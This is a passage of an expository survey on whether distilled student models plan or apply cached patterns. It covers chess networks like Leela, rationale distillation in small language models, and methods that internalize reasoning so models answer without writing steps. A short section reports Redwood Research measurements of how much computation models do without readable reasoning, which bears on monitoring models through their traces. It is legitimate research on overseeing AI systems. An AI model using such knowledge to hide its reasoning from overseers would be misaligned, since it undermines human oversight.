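Nothing prevented the student from choosing an illegal move, so its choices also show how well it had learned the rules. All its moves were legal on familiar types of position, as were 99.6% on puzzles of the type missing from its training. The four illegal moves on those puzzles all involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its king from attack, but the student correctly handled 338 other puzzles with a pinned piece. Even on artificial boards with up to four white rooks and fifteen white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal.

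The student solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles from start to finish and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, so the rules and much of its tactical skill carried over to the unfamiliar boards. But a third queen moves exactly like the first, so a student with stored tactical patterns could apply them to it too. Success on these boards shows that the student can combine familiar pieces in new ways, but not that it plans.

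Chess960 is a harder test. It shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game begins, identically for both sides, but keeps the same rules and goal, so it resembles unlocking the door in the maze. Mészáros and colleagues played the student in tournaments against Stockfish at five deliberately weakened levels. For Horde, a variant with a different goal, they used five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants.

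| Game | Student's legal moves | Share of points it scored | Its place among six players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th |

The student's rating was 115 points above Stockfish level 2 in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. Stockfish searches the same way from any arrangement, so the shuffle affects it less. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in these games, so the student did not have to find its own opening moves, but the unfamiliar positions that followed were still enough to weaken its play.

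The network's first move looks like a habit. It advanced a pawn to c4 or d4 in 72% of the 959 shuffled starting positions. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in 28% of the positions, and its choice varied much more with the arrangement of the pieces.

The student's Lichess rating was 1550 in ordinary fast chess and 1571 in Chess960, which seems to conflict with the tournament results. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people lose as much strength as the student does when they can't rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns. That may be so, but each variant has its own pool of players and ratings, and the student's opponents on Lichess were programs in 86% of its ordinary games and 43% of its Chess960 games. The tournaments are better evidence because the student faced the same opponents in both variants.

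In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and still tries to checkmate Black. Black has the usual pieces but wins by capturing everything White has. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde either, because it is built to checkmate a king. But programmers can change a search program's definition of a won position and keep its search method. They cannot make the same change to the student, because it has no separate part that holds the goal.

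The student finished last, winning 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of its 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its tables imply that 76 is the total for both colours. Some of the losses may be due to illegal moves more than to poor strategy, since a student that attempts illegal moves 4% of the time will do so more than once on average in a game where it makes 40 moves.

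Mészáros and colleagues nevertheless interpret the student's better results when playing Black as a sign of adaptation, because Black has the new objective and the student had learned that capturing pieces helps. But capturing pieces is already a good habit in ordinary chess, so a student that had learned nothing about the new goal would also capture pawns whenever it could.

When the five levels of Fairy-Stockfish played each other, they won 613 games as Black and 387 as White, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The student's ratio was 1.5 to 1. Black's advantage is therefore enough to explain why the student did better as Black. The student also had a familiar set of pieces as Black and only pawns as White. The student's games therefore provide no evidence that it pursued the new goal. A clearer test would use a game in which the habit works against the goal, such as antichess, where a player wins by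 losing every piece.

This failure is limited evidence, however, because the student's input describes the pieces, whose turn it is and a few details such as the right to castle, but not the objective. The missing white king was the only sign in the input that anything had changed. In a devaluation experiment, by contrast, the rat learns that the food now makes it sick. Horde shows how a student behaves when its goal is fixed in its parameters. A student that receives its goal as part of the input might behave differently.

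### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela

A network that plays worse on unfamiliar boards may be relying on stored patterns, or it may be calculating a few moves ahead but less reliably when the board looks strange. To distinguish between these explanations, several researchers have examined the internal activity of Leela's network with the search switched off.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela's network with 109 million parameters, trained on the searches of an earlier version. The network processes a position in 15 successive layers, and each layer has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore test whether the activations for a square contain information about a future move to that square.

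They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were the most likely to require calculation. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about the later rook move when it chooses the knight move.

The researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, such as removing a piece. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's answer changed, that square had held information the answer depended on. Copying the square of the follow-up move in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Of the other squares, leaving out the altered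 square and the first move's landing square, which are bound to matter, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found a path by which this information reaches the decision. A transformer's attention heads pass information between positions, which here are squares. One head in a late layer often passes information from the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one connection reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18% would. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads, which link squares that a particular piece could move between, seem to compute what the follow-up would achieve. When the researchers blocked the relevant ones, the odds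 of the correct move fell by a similar amount in 60% of puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the follow-up move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network represents a move two turns ahead and uses it to choose the current move, although it was trained only to output the current move.

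Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this using 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two good moves. Disturbing the landing square of one move's follow-up often made the network favour the other move, which is consistent with the follow-ups affecting the comparison. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation into thousands of simple features and identified the 100 that most affected each of the two leading moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel.

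Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, which became fainter with distance. The seventh move, counting both sides' moves, was close to the limit, and this is the move that ends a checkmate in four. In tests by Miłosz and colleagues, a newer network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

Part of this decline comes from having to get more moves right in a row, which a rough calculation can separate out. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the network solves those 77.2% of the time, it must have found the first move in about 58.0 / 77.2 = 75% of mates in five. The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two. So the first move also becomes harder to find as the mate gets longer, which fits a look-ahead of limited length.

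None of this proves that the network plans the way a search program does. Cruz accepts that planning and sophisticated pattern matching are hard to tell apart here. A network could learn from many games that a certain knight sacrifice goes with a certain rook move, and then represent the rook move as part of that familiar pattern. The mechanisms seem general in one respect, since the same attention head responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs early or late in a sequence. But the network treats checkmates differently from other tactics, and its use of future moves varies a lot between types of puzzle. Cruz proposes repeating the measurements on positions unlike the training data and under slightly changed rules. This would combine the internal evidence with tests like Chess960 and show whether the look-ahead adapts.

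### Forgotten puzzles

A network may also look ahead correctly and then not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if it stopped after each layer. They turned off the remaining layers and passed the unfinished activations to the part that selects the move. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

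With fifteen layers, an early one might favor the right move by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The landing square of the follow-up move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the connection between the two landing squares lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of that small probability depended on look-ahead.

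The moves that the network played instead have something in common. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one that neither captured a piece nor gave check. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written formulas with which an old version of Stockfish scored features such as the safety of the king. For a feature c and layer ℓ, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves would change the score:

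Δc(ℓ) = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the network would give to move m if it stopped at that layer. The earlier layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. The later ones gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To counteract this shift, the researchers used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way near the end of the network. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it newly solved 519 and newly failed 129.

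This shows that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the size of the recovery probably overstates its role. With the same push, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Leaning towards attack also helps because puzzles reward bold moves. But pushes in random directions helped much less, so disturbing the network is not enough by itself.

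When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the teacher was not the source of the error. Such positions had probably never come up in training, where cautious moves and good moves mostly coincided. As with the locked doors, the training data did little to distinguish two rules, playing cautious moves and playing good ones, but here the student had partly learned both.

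In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. A single step of search, trying both moves and comparing the resulting values, would have corrected the mistake in those puzzles.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in their newer network. White can checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture with check. When the researchers removed a white pawn near White's king that plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mate rose to 91.7%. Silencing the internal feature that registers this pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that the network had given too much weight to defence. This is a single position, and the network misses very few mates in one, but the pawn would not affect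 a player that checked whether the move gives mate.

A single student can thus contain both look-ahead and cached preferences, so finding one does not rule out the other. Its behaviour depends on which one controls the output. Simply removing the preferences is not the answer. When Sandmann and colleagues had the network choose its moves just before the last layer, where much of the overriding happens, its rating fell from 2268 to 1670. The last layer improves the choice in most positions and does harm mainly where the winning move looks dangerous.

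Further training can help a little. Miłosz and colleagues studied a network that ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. They had the network play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning, which raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. But the training only promoted moves that were already ranked near the top, and the network still failed every puzzle whose solution had started with a probability below about 5%.

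## Early language-model students trained on copied answers and explanations

The chess students learned from numbers produced by a search, whereas a language-model student usually learns from text. That text has a tone, a layout and often an explanation, as well as the teacher's conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, researchers began to separate these elements to see which ones a small student picks up. Their students were far weaker than current models, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the experiments are still relevant to whether copying a teacher's explanations gives a student the teacher's reasoning.

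### Copying ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, developers began training open models on published conversations with it. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own students. They started from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's openly available LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. It included some 50,000 dialogues that users had shared on a website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public chat servers. ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so the students learned from its text alone.

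About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

On benchmarks with checkable answers, however, such as exam questions, programming problems and factual questions, the students trained on the broad collection did no better than the original LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. Adding more ChatGPT data did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

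The raters had apparently responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. Two separate ChatGPT answers matched in this respect 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers before training and 98% after. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong throughout. A crowd worker without expertise in the subject could easily miss the errors.

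Gudibande and colleagues also tried narrow imitation. Starting from ten real examples, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Students trained only on these improved:

| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
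| After narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training closed 7 points of the larger student's 11-point gap. Six thousand answers can't cover everything the benchmark asks, so much of the gain probably came from learning to retrieve facts the student already had and to state them briefly. Students may also have lost points after broad imitation without forgetting facts, because the benchmark accepts only exact matches and a student trained to converse may put a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks.

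They interpret their results to mean that the students learned the teacher's style but not its knowledge. In their view, a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, the initial training on a vast amount of text, and later fine-tuning on a smaller dataset teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They also warn that a student copying answers from a better-informed teacher may learn to guess, because it practises stating things it doesn't know.

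Later experiments support the warning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, its tendency to make up facts rose in proportion. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces the damage to interference between similar names. After a model learned that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about a meaningless code did not have this effect. A form of self-distillation let the model learn new facts while keeping its old ones.

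In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models fixed most of their style and format errors after about 100 training examples, but their reasoning on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more data. So a student that has copied only a teacher's manner may lack the teacher's skill because it has seen too few examples of the task. The ChatGPT conversations covered many topics with few examples of each, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would require a far larger and more varied collection.

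### Explanations as a second task

Other researchers trained each student for a single task instead of broad imitation, and added explanations to the answers. Papers of the time called these explanations rationales. They were short reasoning traces, usually a sentence or two. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) got the rationales for *Distilling Step-by-Step!* from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They showed PaLM about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, and PaLM then wrote rationales and answers for new questions.

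Suppose a room is 11 feet by 15 feet and its owner already has 16 square feet of carpet. To cover the floor, she needs another 11 × 15 − 16 = 149 square feet. A student trained only on such answers has to infer from many problems that area is length times width, while a student also trained on the rationale is given that rule directly.

The student learns two tasks. A prefix in front of the question x tells it whether to produce the label y or the rationale r, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

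L = −log p(y | x, label prefix) − λ · Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | x, rationale prefix, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

where λ sets the weight of the second task. In use, the developer supplies only the label prefix, so the student answers at once and never writes a rationale. It is a direct-answer student, and the rationales have affected it only by changing its parameters during training.

In Hsieh and colleagues' best-known result, a T5 model (an older Google language model) with 770 million parameters outscored PaLM on ANLI after training on 80% of the available data. ANLI is a deliberately difficult test of whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The same T5 trained on labels alone did not match PaLM even with all the data.

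PaLM was only partly the teacher here, because it supplied the rationales while people had supplied the labels. PaLM also saw only a few examples before answering, whereas the student had trained on thousands. When Hsieh and colleagues used PaLM's own labels, they needed a T5 with 11 billion parameters, still about a fiftieth of PaLM's size, to beat PaLM on ANLI. On a small set of arithmetic word problems, even that size of student fell short of PaLM until they added problems from another collection.

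Hsieh and colleagues also trained a 220-million-parameter student to write the rationale and then the label in a single output. On ANLI it scored 43.5%, about the same as a student trained without rationales (43.6%), while the two-task student reached 49.6%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices, writing the rationale first was slightly worse than training without rationales, 61.4% against 62.2%. Explanations helped most when the student did not have to produce them before answering, which would be surprising if they helped by letting the student reason.

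Weaker explanations also helped. Rationales from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, raised the two-task student's score on ANLI to 48.2% and gave about three quarters of the improvement that PaLM's did.

### Scrambled explanations

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, set out to explain why rationales help. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a written reasoning trace.) Their teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it each question with the correct answer and asked for a rationale. Then they trained three small students, some with the rationale before the answer, some with it after, and some with its words in random order. The results on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%, were as follows:

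| Training text, in order | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |

GPT-2 gained 4.1 points when trained with a rationale before the answer and 7.8 when the rationale came after it. Scrambling the rationale after the answer lowered its score by only 1.4 points, or about 16 questions on a test set of 1,140, which could be chance. The results fell in the same order for the other two students and in most of the comparisons on two other sets of questions.

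A look at the losses shows why this points to a richer training signal. With the rationale r first, the loss is

L = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

and with the answer y first, it is

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

Both sums equal the negative log of the probability that the student gives to the rationale and answer together, so both versions train it on the same content. But in the second version the student answers from the question alone, and the first term is exactly the loss of an ordinary direct-answer student. The rationale comes too late to help the student work out the answer, so it can raise accuracy only through the second term, which adjusts the parameters that also produce the answer.

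These adjustments seem to teach the student mostly which words belong with which question. One training question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale mentions the bodybuilder's greater strength. To predict "strength", "throw" and "faster" after this question, a student has to connect bodybuilders with strength, and strength with throwing. Word order matters little for learning such connections.

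Wadhwa and colleagues tested how many words of a rationale a student needed. They estimated how strongly each word affected a trained student's answer and kept the 15 most influential, out of an average of 36. GPT-2 scored 71.3% when trained on answers followed by only these words, and 71.2% when the words were scrambled. It scored 63.8% with words that merely resembled the answer and 63.1% with no rationale, so the words had to link the question to the answer.

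The low scores in the last row of the table have a different cause. A student trained on scrambled rationales followed by answers has to write its own scrambled rationale before it can answer, and its answer is based partly on that text. This shows that what a student writes first can make its answer worse, but it doesn't show that a coherent rationale helps because the student reasons through it.

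The comparison between the two unscrambled orders is also flawed. The teacher already had the correct answer when it wrote its rationales, so some of them open by stating it, as in "The answer is B because". A student that copies this pattern gives its answer before any reasons, even when it is trained to write the rationale first. The experiment therefore partly compares two ways of answering first, and may understate how much a student could gain from reasoning before it answers.

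The results show that students keep most of the benefit on these questions even when they answer without writing out any reasoning. They don't show whether the student reasons internally or has stored a larger set of associations. One way to tell would be to ask the student which of the two people could more easily crawl through a narrow window. A student that has only linked bodybuilders with winning would choose wrongly. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test such changes, and their students answered the same kind of questions they had trained on.

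### Where writing the steps first matters

Multiple-choice commonsense questions are easy to answer before explaining, since one remembered fact is often enough. Arithmetic may need intermediate results that a small student can't keep track of unless it writes them down.

In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared answering before explaining with explaining before answering on 12 tasks, using explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their GPT-2 student scored 56.4% on CommonsenseQA when it answered first and 35.0% when it explained first. They argue that a small student makes minor errors in its explanation and then bases its answer on them. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the student scored 7.0% when it explained first and 6.6% when it answered first. Both scores are so low that the comparison is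 weak evidence about arithmetic.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained a larger student, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, on 18 tasks, either with GPT-3.5's rationales before the answers or with answers alone. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four sets of mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues did not try placing the rationales after the answers, so some of this gain could again come from the training signal. But the gain is several times what Wadhwa and colleagues saw from rationales in any position, and the most natural explanation is that the student used its written steps. The finding from commonsense questions therefore probably does not hold for mathematics.

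More recent work with larger models finds that putting the explanation second still helps, within limits. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This instruction alone, without any training, improved accuracy in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. They then trained ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on justifications, counting the loss only on the words after the answer:

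L = −Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | x, y, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁)

where c is the justification. Although the answer itself contributed nothing to the loss, the trained models answered more accurately than the originals in 91% of cases. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model which expects to justify its answer already computes some of the justification while choosing it. If so, a student that answers first might do some reasoning without writing it, and the rationale after the answer would be training that hidden step. The scrambled rationales count against this as a full explanation for the small students, since a jumble of words leaves no argument to prepare.

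In one comparison, a 24-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% on difficult science questions with the instruction alone. Training on its own justifications raised the score to 45.2%, while training on a stronger model's justifications lowered it to 36.4%. Immediate answers to hard mathematics problems were still mostly wrong. On one set of university-run competition problems, a 70-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 9.9% with the instruction and to 11.8% after training. Sin and colleagues accept that such problems may still need reasoning before the answer.

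### Whether the answer depends on the explanation

Even a student that writes its rationale first might ignore it when answering. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing half of the tokens in the student's rationale at random and having the student answer from the damaged version.

A 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1% accuracy on CommonsenseQA because it had made little use of its own explanations. It was slightly more accurate than the other students in the comparison, so its accuracy did not reveal this problem. Larger students were even more accurate, but their rationales were less helpful for predicting their answers, presumably because these students could answer more questions without rationales.

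This is consistent with the collapse that Wadhwa and colleagues saw with scrambled rationales. Their students were trained on jumbled text and had to generate it, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a student on readable rationales and damaged them only when it answered. A student that has learned to answer directly from the question can ignore a damaged rationale.

Wang and colleagues partly blame the training data. Of 100 rationales they checked from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, 42 gave no information beyond the question and 37 did not justify the answer. When prompted to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, their own teacher model, GPT-NeoX, wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. Such rationales don't help a student predict the answer, so it learns to ignore them.

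Their first remedy was to make the teacher prefer words that depend on the answer. At each step the teacher picks the token t with the highest value of

log p(t | q, a) + log [ p(t | q, a) / p(t | q, a′) ]

where q is the question and the text so far, a is the correct answer, and a′ is a wrong answer or none. A token that is equally likely with either answer gets nothing from the second term. In the strawberry case, the teacher now wrote that the spine supports the body. Annotators found that 63% of the new rationales supported their answers, up from 48%.

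The second remedy was counterfactual training. The teacher also wrote rationales r′ for wrong answers a′, and the student learned to give the wrong answer when it received the wrong rationale, which added a term to its loss:

L = −log p(r, a | q) − log p(a′ | q, r′)

The same question now appears with two different answers, so the student can't fit all the data by memorizing one answer per question and has to use the rationale. After this training, damaging the rationales lowered accuracy more and correcting them raised it more, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

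As in the maze, the extra data do not force the student to reason. It can learn to take the answer from the rationale, and it then follows a bad rationale as readily as a good one. Counterfactual training makes the answer depend on the rationale the student writes, but the student may still write that rationale from memory.

Students sometimes use the reasoning they write, even on commonsense questions. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that students distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed their initial answer after writing a reasoning trace in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for models trained in other ways.

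## Training a model to skip its reasoning and answer directly

Several methods are designed to keep the benefit of a reasoning trace without generating one. A model reasons at length, and a student, often a copy of the same model, learns to give only the conclusion, which caches the result of the reasoning.

### Keeping the conclusion and discarding the steps

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, named their method System 2 distillation after psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). They used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, as both teacher and student. The model first answers each training question x several times with a slow method that writes intermediate text. The researchers keep a question only if its answers are consistent enough. They then delete the intermediate text and fine-tune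 the model to give the agreed answer a directly, with the loss −log p(a | x). The method doesn't require training questions with known correct answers.

The slow method depends on the task. For two of the tasks, the model rewrites the question in more detail and then answers its own version. One is joining the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb", and the other is tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. When a trivia question comes with a misleading hint, the model first rewrites the prompt to remove the hint. To judge which of two chatbot answers is better, it lists criteria, scores the answers on each one separately and averages the scores. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, it writes out its working.

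| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Questions with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging answers (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the last-letters task, the student scored more than twice as high as its teacher. Filtering helped, because the most common answer among eight attempts is more reliable than a single attempt, but the student reached 87.5% even without the filter. The teacher's correct answers all follow one rule, while its mistakes probably have little in common, so the rule is the easiest thing for the student to learn. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on its own filtered direct answers, without any slow method, and it reached 69.5%. More than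 half of the improvement therefore did not depend on the slow method.

The same control gave no improvement on coin flips, so the student did gain something from the slow method on that task. Part of what it gained seems to have been the knowledge that flipping means reversing. When the researchers put this definition in the untrained model's prompt, its score rose to as much as 66.8%. The definition is the same for every question, so a student can learn it once and apply it to all of them.

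The student that learned to cope with misleading hints may have picked up an equally simple habit, such as ignoring all hints. Giving it correct hints backed by good reasons would test this, since it should use them if it weighs the evidence. On 50 questions without misleading hints, it scored 78.6%, compared with 73.8% for the untrained model, so the training did not lower its accuracy on those questions.

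The judge is the best evidence of transfer. It used 4 tokens per verdict, compared with about 2,100 for the slow method, and agreed with people more often (72.4% against 64.5%) on an unfamiliar set of questions from eight subject areas. It also changed its verdict less often when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, though they had trained it only on verdicts that stayed the same after such a swap.

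Training the model to answer directly clearly failed on school mathematics. The student trained on 7,461 answers that the model had reached by writing out its working, of which 57% were correct. It did no better than the untrained model. Each problem needs its own calculation, so no single lesson applies to all of them.

### What fits into a single pass

In one pass through a transformer, each step that builds on an earlier one must happen in a later layer, so the fixed number of layers limits how many steps the model can chain. A reasoning trace removes this limit because each new token starts again at the first layer with the earlier results available.

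Suppose a prompt lists lockers in random order, each containing a note that names the next locker to open, and asks where a chain of ten notes ends. A four-layer network that follows one note per layer can follow only four notes before it has to answer. If it can write down each locker as it finds it, it can complete the chain in ten short passes. It could also answer without writing anything down if each layer doubled the number of notes followed. The first layer would work out where two notes lead from every locker at once, the second where four lead, and so on, so four layers would cover sixteen notes. But the network would have to learn this method in training, and a chain of twenty notes would still be too long.

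William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under widely held assumptions about computational complexity, a transformer of fixed depth that must answer immediately cannot solve certain problems for inputs of every length, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. If it can write a trace whose length grows in proportion to the input, it can simulate any process that moves step by step among a fixed set of states. With a trace that grows polynomially, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time. These results concern what some setting of the parameters could compute as inputs grow. They don't establish that training will find that setting, or that a particular school problem is too long for a particular model.

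Depth probably isn't the main reason Yu and colleagues failed on school mathematics, since solutions to these problems take only a few steps and a model of that size has dozens of layers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained Mistral 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters, on 378,000 such problems with correct answers but no working, and it solved 38% of the test problems directly. The base models differ, but the amount and quality of the training data must account for much of the gap.

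*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, quantifies the limit. It adapts a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, who measure the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that does not pass through something people can read, such as the words of a trace. This length depends on the architecture. A model that fed its internal activity back to itself without turning it into words could compute for much longer between readable tokens than an ordinary transformer can.

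Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* tests existing models on easy mathematics problems that they must answer immediately. It reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. These times are approximate because another AI model estimated them. A larger 2026 study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers several domains and finds that the horizon without written reasoning doubles about once a year. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling every 182 days. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 4 and the second by about 16.

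The two rates diverge after GPT-4, and Redwood attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ. Redwood's benchmarks include some questions that test only factual recall, so part of the slower growth may come from models knowing more facts.

### Removing the steps one at a time

Training a student only on final answers doesn't show it how to reach them. A more gradual approach teaches the steps first and then removes them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early version. An extra network learns to predict, from the question alone, the internal activations of a teacher that writes out its reasoning, and the student uses this prediction in place of the written steps.

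Deng and colleagues later found a simpler way. They train a model to write the full working z₁ to zₘ and then the answer y. In later stages they delete the first s tokens of the working and continue training with the loss

L = −log p(zₛ₊₁ … zₘ, y | x)

where s grows until nothing is left but the answer. Take 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 48 + 360 = 408. The model writes numbers backwards, because that makes the digits easier to predict, so it begins with "84 + 063" and then "804". In the next stage it has to start from "4 + 063", then from "+ 063", and after six stages it writes "804" at once. At each stage the network has to do only slightly more of the work internally than it could already do.

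Results were worse when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, or deleted from the end of the reasoning instead of the beginning. To keep training stable, they cleared the optimizer's record of past updates after each deletion and occasionally removed a few extra tokens ahead of schedule.

GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) answered 29% of four-digit multiplications correctly when trained on answers alone, and almost none with five digits or more. The 2023 method reached 97% with four digits but only 10% with five. Gradual removal reached 99% with nine digits, which was as accurate as writing out the working and 11 times faster. With eleven digits, the model still needed to write out some of the steps, but it got more than 70% right and was four times faster than writing out all of them.

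There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and the model trained on 808,000 examples, so it cannot have memorized all the products. It must have learned a procedure that it carries out inside the network, which shows that a direct answer can come from computation as well as from memory. But Deng and colleagues trained and tested each model on numbers of a single length, so they don't report whether the procedure works for other lengths. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) finds that internalized reasoning generalizes poorly beyond the training distribution, and cites similar observations about arithmetic in language models.

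On school mathematics the gains were smaller:

| Accuracy on GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 13% | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| Steps gradually removed | 30% | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| Writes out the steps | 41% | 44% | 74% | 68% |

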